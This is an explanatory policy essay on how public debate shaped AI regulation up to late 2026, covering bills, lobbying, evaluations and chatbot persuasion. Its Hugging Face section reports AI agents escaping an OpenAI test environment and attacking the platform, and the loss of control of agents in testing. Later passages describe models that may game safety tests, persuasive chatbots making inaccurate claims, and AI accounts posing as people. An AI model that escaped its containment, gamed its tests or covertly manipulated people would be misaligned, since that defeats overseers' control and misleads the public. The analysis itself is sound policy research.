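That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The statement contained no demands, so the head of a laboratory could sign it without changing any plans. Vague statements can also outscore specific warnings on Polis, because they are easier to agree with.

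Governments did much more after this statement than after the letter. Eight days later Britain announced an international summit on AI safety, and 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration in November. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July, and in October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, recall this as a time when governments competed to lead in setting standards.

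It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused. ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing products in history, and officials would have wanted a policy on it anyway. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a Mission: Impossible film with a rogue AI as its villain had also added to the president's worries. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

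The third statement came in October 2025, again from the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Hinton and Prince Harry. The number later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute was especially pleased that both Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, had signed.

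American policy then moved the other way. Within a month, Republicans in Congress were again trying to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A bill to ban superintelligence reached Congress eleven months after the statement.

By then the heads of the companies had changed their position too. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. Amodei, Altman, Musk and others then said that development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Trump resisted a slowdown. Some experts quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News,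 2026) suspected that the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set their own safety terms.

### Wide support, low priority

Most people polled want governments to regulate AI. Helberger and colleagues surveyed six countries in 2025 and found that citizens did not favour deregulation. The same year, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% of whom said AI needed regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people in Britain would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws on it, up from 62% two years earlier.

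Worry about AI varies much more between countries than between American parties. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The figure was 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats. In a Gallup poll of Americans that year, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

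Politicians disagree about AI, but not neatly by party. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Bannon attended the same AI conference in September 2026, while Trump was at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). AI has so far avoided the partisan split that global warming went through, though a single president taking a firm position could still cause one.

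People give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster, so these majorities are weak evidence of what they would give up for regulation. Gallup also asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and in 2025 about 1% or fewer named advancing technology. AI was far more prominent a year later, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) describes it as rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign. Much of the new concern was also unrelated to losing control of AI. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year before.

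A small calculation shows why a legislator might ignore a majority like this. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 favour an AI safety bill and 30,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 2% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the bill gains 700 votes and loses 600. If an industry group then spends enough on advertising to turn 2% of the district against anyone who backs the bill, the legislator loses another 2,000 votes, far more than the net gain of 100. The advertisements need not mention AI. But if 5% of the supporters would change their vote over the bill, the legislator would gain 3,500 votes, more than the 2,600 lost to the opponents and the advertising.

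The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this imbalance in 1965. A company with billions of dollars at stake has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while each citizen's share of the benefit from a rule is too small to justify much effort.

### Campaign money in 2026

The midterm elections of November 2026 offer a test, because the AI industry spent heavily and openly on them. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backed a rival network, Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards. AI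 super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future, which had industry money, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI. Public First, which wanted regulation, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores, and it probably frightened some legislators, but it did not produce a nominee who opposed regulation.

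After that the networks avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and quoted observers who attributed the retreat to public anger over data centres and jobs. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The largest sum spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans, so AI money may have made little difference either way.

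These results suggest that lobbying does not always beat weak public support. They fit the calculation above fairly well, since the money had much less influence once voters had a visible reason to care. Lobbying was more effective in legislatures and governors' offices, where few voters were following the wording of legislation.

### What became of the bills

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
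|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Require safety plans, outside audits and a means of shutting down the largest models | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Impose similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
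| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Set federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents, and limit state rules on them | Introduced, with its sponsors revising it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Congress | Ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to turn the debate into law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Both houses passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

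Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size, so that objection can't fully explain the veto. The biggest change was in developers' duties. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or an annual outside audit. It mainly requires disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act was also loosened. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the bill before signing it, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

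Neither state had any law on frontier AI in 2023, and both now do, which is a point in favour of public debate. However, the companies got nearly every prohibition removed. Disclosure still has some value, because regulators can hold a company to a safety promise it has published.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing an AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of disempowering humanity. According to the sponsors' summary, work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written rules, and offenders could face 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. In November 2026 the magazine Reason objected that a definition this broad would make today's AI criminal. The objection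 has some force, since current models already match people at many tasks and the summary doesn't make clear how many tasks count as a broad range. That month Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Both federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

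### Attempts to override the states

Because Congress passed so little, companies that wanted fewer rules mainly targeted state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Governors, state legislators and attorneys general of both parties objected, and the California Attorney General wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose it. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

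Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national standard that would burden companies as little as possible. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft statement that would treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. No court had ruled on the legal theory behind them by late November. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

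However, a threat can work without a court ruling. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before a judge had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that mostly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

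The FRONTIER Act shows movement in the opposite direction. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill they later introduced would still bar states from adding duties for developers in three areas. After the midterms, Trahan published an explanation calling instead for a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. The election probably influenced that change more than three years of open letters did.

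### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The attack was a concrete example of the loss of control that people had been warning about for years.

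Of the three kinds of response that followed, OpenAI's own was the quickest. Axios reported on 18 August that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a longer list of measures and a second, wider pause from 20 September to 1 October, which covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. The second pause was partly a response to an incident in which a research model had gained limited access to the internet. But it also began eight days after Altman had publicly endorsed a slowdown, when carrying on as usual would have been embarrassing. No law required either pause, and OpenAI decided when each one ended.

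The second response came from federal officials. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Its power to pursue unfair or deceptive business practices comes from a 1938 law that doesn't mention AI.

California took the third step on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the investigation began after the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces this problem and that the suit singles it out.

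The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a section of the civil code on public nuisances that dates from 1872. Neither law was written with AI in mind. An unfair competition claim can be based on violations of other statutes, so newer AI laws may still help the case. But SB 53 is a poor fit for the break-in, because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some kinds of deception by a model also count.

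SB 53 might have given the state more information if its drafters had set a lower threshold for disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical reports and cooperated.

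### Did the debate matter?

On one reading, public debate helped make a fast response possible. Bonta's case depends on showing that the attack was foreseeable, and years of public warnings are good evidence of that. The complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade, and quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control. It also accuses the company of breaking public promises about testing its models safely. OpenAI made those promises partly because so many people were asking about safety. In 2022 a prosecutor would have had fewer promises to quote and much less outside expertise to draw on.

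The debate also affected politicians directly, which an ordinary computer break-in probably would not have done. Six days after the company heads endorsed a slowdown, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Other likely presidential candidates published plans within weeks.

On the other reading, debate changed little until something went wrong. For more than three years, campaigners had Nobel laureates' signatures and majority support in polls, but they won only two state disclosure laws and a federal order that lasted 15 months. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training within a month and California sued within four. Harm to users had prompted officials to act even before July. Florida sued OpenAI in June over what ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier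 Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), and eight more states followed in October. In 2025 Congress quickly passed a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Teenage victims had campaigned for it, and only two members of the House voted no.

The second reading explains the timing better, since nearly every forceful step came soon after an incident or in response to identifiable victims. The first reading explains what officials did once they acted, since California treated the attack as a failure to control AI rather than just looking for a careless engineer. The September calls for a slowdown might have come without the break-in, because the resignation at Anthropic prompted them, but company heads had heard such warnings before without slowing down.

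The incident and the debate together had produced only limited restraint by early December. OpenAI had resumed training. California's suit could take years, and a judge's order would bind only one company. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) had described the warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. Lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but almost five months after the attack, Congress had not passed one that required frontier developers to contain the models they test.

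## What limits public debate as a way to steer AI

Legislators debating a bill on frontier AI mostly argue about models that companies have already released. The companies test stronger ones in private, often months before anyone outside can examine them. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without its maker's permission, whereas Clair Patterson could show how lead was spreading by measuring it in seawater and polar ice, without asking the petrol companies.

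### Evidence the companies keep back

In the autumn of 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to find out whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI helps to build better AI, governments have less time to respond. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing records and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

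Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers. That is a safety argument if a faster race is dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them.

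A company's public report can also sound more certain than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

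METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. The outside review, though redacted, may have contributed to that.

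The other way such evidence gets out is through employees. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

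Outsiders can't settle this dispute because the material is confidential. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw three people lose their jobs have a reason to tell an evaluator less. The Chinese laboratories that held the coronavirus genome in early January 2020 had a similar reason to share less.

### When secrecy is justified

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods. Publishing them would have given criminals the attacks before banks and hospitals could change their systems. Even the two companies don't expect to finish changing their own systems until the first half of 2027.

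This secrecy does fairly little harm to public debate. The public knows that the weaknesses exist, that newer "post-quantum" standards don't share them, and that the government wants everyone to switch, and lacks only the details of how to exploit them. In July, Anthropic had openly described two other attacks, one on a new digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The redactions in METR's assessment are harder to defend on these grounds because they hide evidence of how large a danger is, as well as details that a rival could copy.

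The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) calls for careful disclosure without slower research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She argues that people can trust a code only after many experts have tried to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument is strong for cryptography, where a replacement for the weak codes already exists. It is weaker for AI systems that might escape control, because nobody has a tested replacement for them and more time might be worth having.

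### Audits, whistleblowers and incident reports

Laws already cover parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What exists in early December 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Voluntary reviews such as METR's, and an EU code of practice that asks its signatories for external evaluations, with exceptions | Companies control much of the access and can redact the results |
| Whistleblower protection | California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to officials or inside the company | Reports to journalists or private evaluators |
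| Incident reporting | Developers must report to California within 15 days, and to New York within 72 hours from January 2027 | In California, most losses of control that injure nobody |
| Disclosure duties | SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally | Companies may redact trade secrets if they explain why |

The summaries of internal risks are valuable because they cover models the public has never seen. But they go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. SB 53 would probably not have protected an employee who talked to METR, because its list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators.

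Outside reviewers whom AI companies choose to let in do sometimes criticize those companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, for example, that a survey of model use had too small a sample to provide much evidence about risk. But a company can decline to invite such a reviewer back. When a Senate subcommittee heard testimony on AI agent incidents in September, it was relying on METR, which OpenAI had chosen to let in. METR's president told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

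Drug regulation handles this better. A manufacturer has to give the regulator its trial data and production secrets, and the regulator publishes its decision without the secrets. An AI law could likewise guarantee an auditor access and let a public official, rather than the company, decide what to redact.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that took a long time to develop, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a safety test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Researchers need open evidence to work out better standards, and neither one auditor with private access nor many commentators reading the same redacted report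 can replace those researchers.

### Eleven doublings

Even complete openness would not solve the pacing problem. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time skilled people take when METR tests them. The model tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

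The EU AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. In that time, something that doubles every 3.6 months would double 10.8 times, growing about 1,800 times larger (2^10.8).

| Law | Months from proposal to law | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act | 7 | 4 times | 2 times |
| California's SB 53 | 9 | 6 times | 2.4 times |
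| EU AI Act | 39 | 1,800 times | 48 times |

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, seven months, was based on models from 2019 to early 2025 and is the better guide to what happened while the EU was writing its law. The 1,800-fold increase is what a legislature starting today would face if the present trend held, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 1,800 gives about 24 years of full-time work, which is longer than any existing test.

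The horizon is also a weaker guide to ordinary work than its name suggests. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's at an 80% success rate.

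Statisticians have found further problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects the early part of the trend more than today's models, which are well past that range. METR (2026) also reports that, because its set of tasks is limited, estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

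The speed of the trend is more certain than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different ways of treating the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. A 10% change in either direction would put growth over 39 months between 900-fold and 4,200-fold. None of these numbers measures risk, because longer tasks aren't dangerous in proportion to their length. But even 48-fold growth is enough to make obsolete a law that describes what models can do when it is drafted.

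### Rules that follow measured ability

Many rules still work after such growth. A duty to report accidents, for example, applies equally whether a model can work for an hour or a year. Rules that rely on fixed numbers become outdated much faster. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a developer that learns to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation could fall outside the law. A California department reviews the law's definitions each year but can only recommend changes. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself and can add a model because of its abilities, which makes the EU's rules closer in flexibility to the Montreal Protocol.

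AI companies already tie some of their own restrictions to tests. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and at first limited the model's strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. This was far quicker than legislation, but OpenAI set the threshold itself and can change it. A law could still tie restrictions to tests but have a public body set the threshold.

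The threshold for regulation has to be well below the capability that lawmakers are worried about. Suppose a legislature wants safeguards in place before any model can complete 100-hour attacks, and the regulator needs six months to test a model and enforce the rule. At 3.6 months per doubling, the length of attack that models can complete grows 3.2 times in that period, so the rule should apply from about 32 hours. If the measurement could also be wrong by a factor of two, a 16-hour threshold is safer.

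Tests may fail to measure AI models' abilities when those measurements matter most. METR's older test set had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR called results above 16 hours unreliable. If measurement fails, a law that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold would never take effect. The law could instead treat a model as over the threshold until its developer shows otherwise, which would give companies a reason to pay for better tests and to reveal more. Citizens and legislators could debate the thresholds beforehand.

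### Chatbots as campaigners

All this assumes that people form their own views about AI, but they increasingly form them in conversation with AI. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again.

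Conversations with an AI model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Packing the conversation with facts, or claims that looked like facts, was more effective. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%.

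The more persuasive models were also less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims that could be checked were inaccurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on giving information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. This may be because a model that has to give many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts adding inaccurate ones.

The same month, in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments around three elections. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the shifts were around 10 points. Here too, the chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers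 stopped them from using these. The chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

These effects are large for political advertising, but the researchers paid people to take part. If a campaign got 2% of voters to have such a conversation and moved each of them by 10 points, average opinion would shift by 0.2 points. Companies with popular chatbots already have a large audience, so a slight lean in a model's usual answers about AI regulation could reach hundreds of millions of users, on a subject in which its maker has billions at stake. Nobody has shown that a company has done this, and outsiders would struggle to detect it without regular tests.

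### Accounts that pretend to be people

People in the experiments knew they were talking to a machine, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested what happens when people don't know. From late 2024 they secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months, and some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. Users credited the accounts with changing their minds more than 100 times, and learned they were AI only when the researchers told the moderators. The team dropped its plans to publish after protests, so the persuasion figures never went through peer review, but it is harder to dispute that users failed to notice the accounts were AI.

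In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned of "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep distinct personalities, divide up the work and adjust to what gets a response. A simulation by Luca Luceri and colleagues suggests that swarms would need little instruction. AI agents told only which other agents were on their side coordinated almost as closely as agents that discussed and voted on a strategy. But simulated users are much simpler than real ones, and nobody has measured how much a real swarm has changed public opinion.

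Swarms would do the most harm at the step where people judge together, because they make one operator's view look like many separate ones. AI-written comments and fake poll responses could also mislead officials. In 2025 Sean Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of the checks pollsters use to catch careless or automated answers. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. A survey that invites randomly chosen addresses by post is much safer than one anybody can join.

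Since 2019, California has banned the use of undisclosed bots to influence how people vote, and the EU AI Act requires chatbots to tell users what they are. Someone running a secret swarm of bots will ignore both rules. Labels may not help much even where people follow the rules. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Giving researchers access to platforms' data is more promising, since a swarm's timing and shared targets can reveal it when its wording doesn't. The EU's Digital Services Act already entitles approved researchers to such data from the largest platforms. Schroeder and colleagues also want an international observatory to collect evidence of these campaigns.

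### Chatbots that correct mistakes

Persuasive AI can also improve a debate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they saw for it. The participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. Unlike a leaflet or a label on a post, a chatbot can respond to the particular reasons a person gives.

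But the method also works for false claims. In experiments with 2,724 Americans that Costello and colleagues released in January 2026, GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory when told to argue for it about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, raised belief nearly as well as a version without them. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

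This suggests that a duty of accuracy would favour true claims over false ones without banning persuasion. The EU's code of practice partly serves this aim by listing harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, though the developers mostly do the assessing themselves. Independent researchers could ask every popular chatbot the same contested questions each month, including questions about AI regulation, and publish how accurate and how one-sided the answers were. They could do much of this without any new law, because anyone with an account can use the released models, unlike those still in testing.
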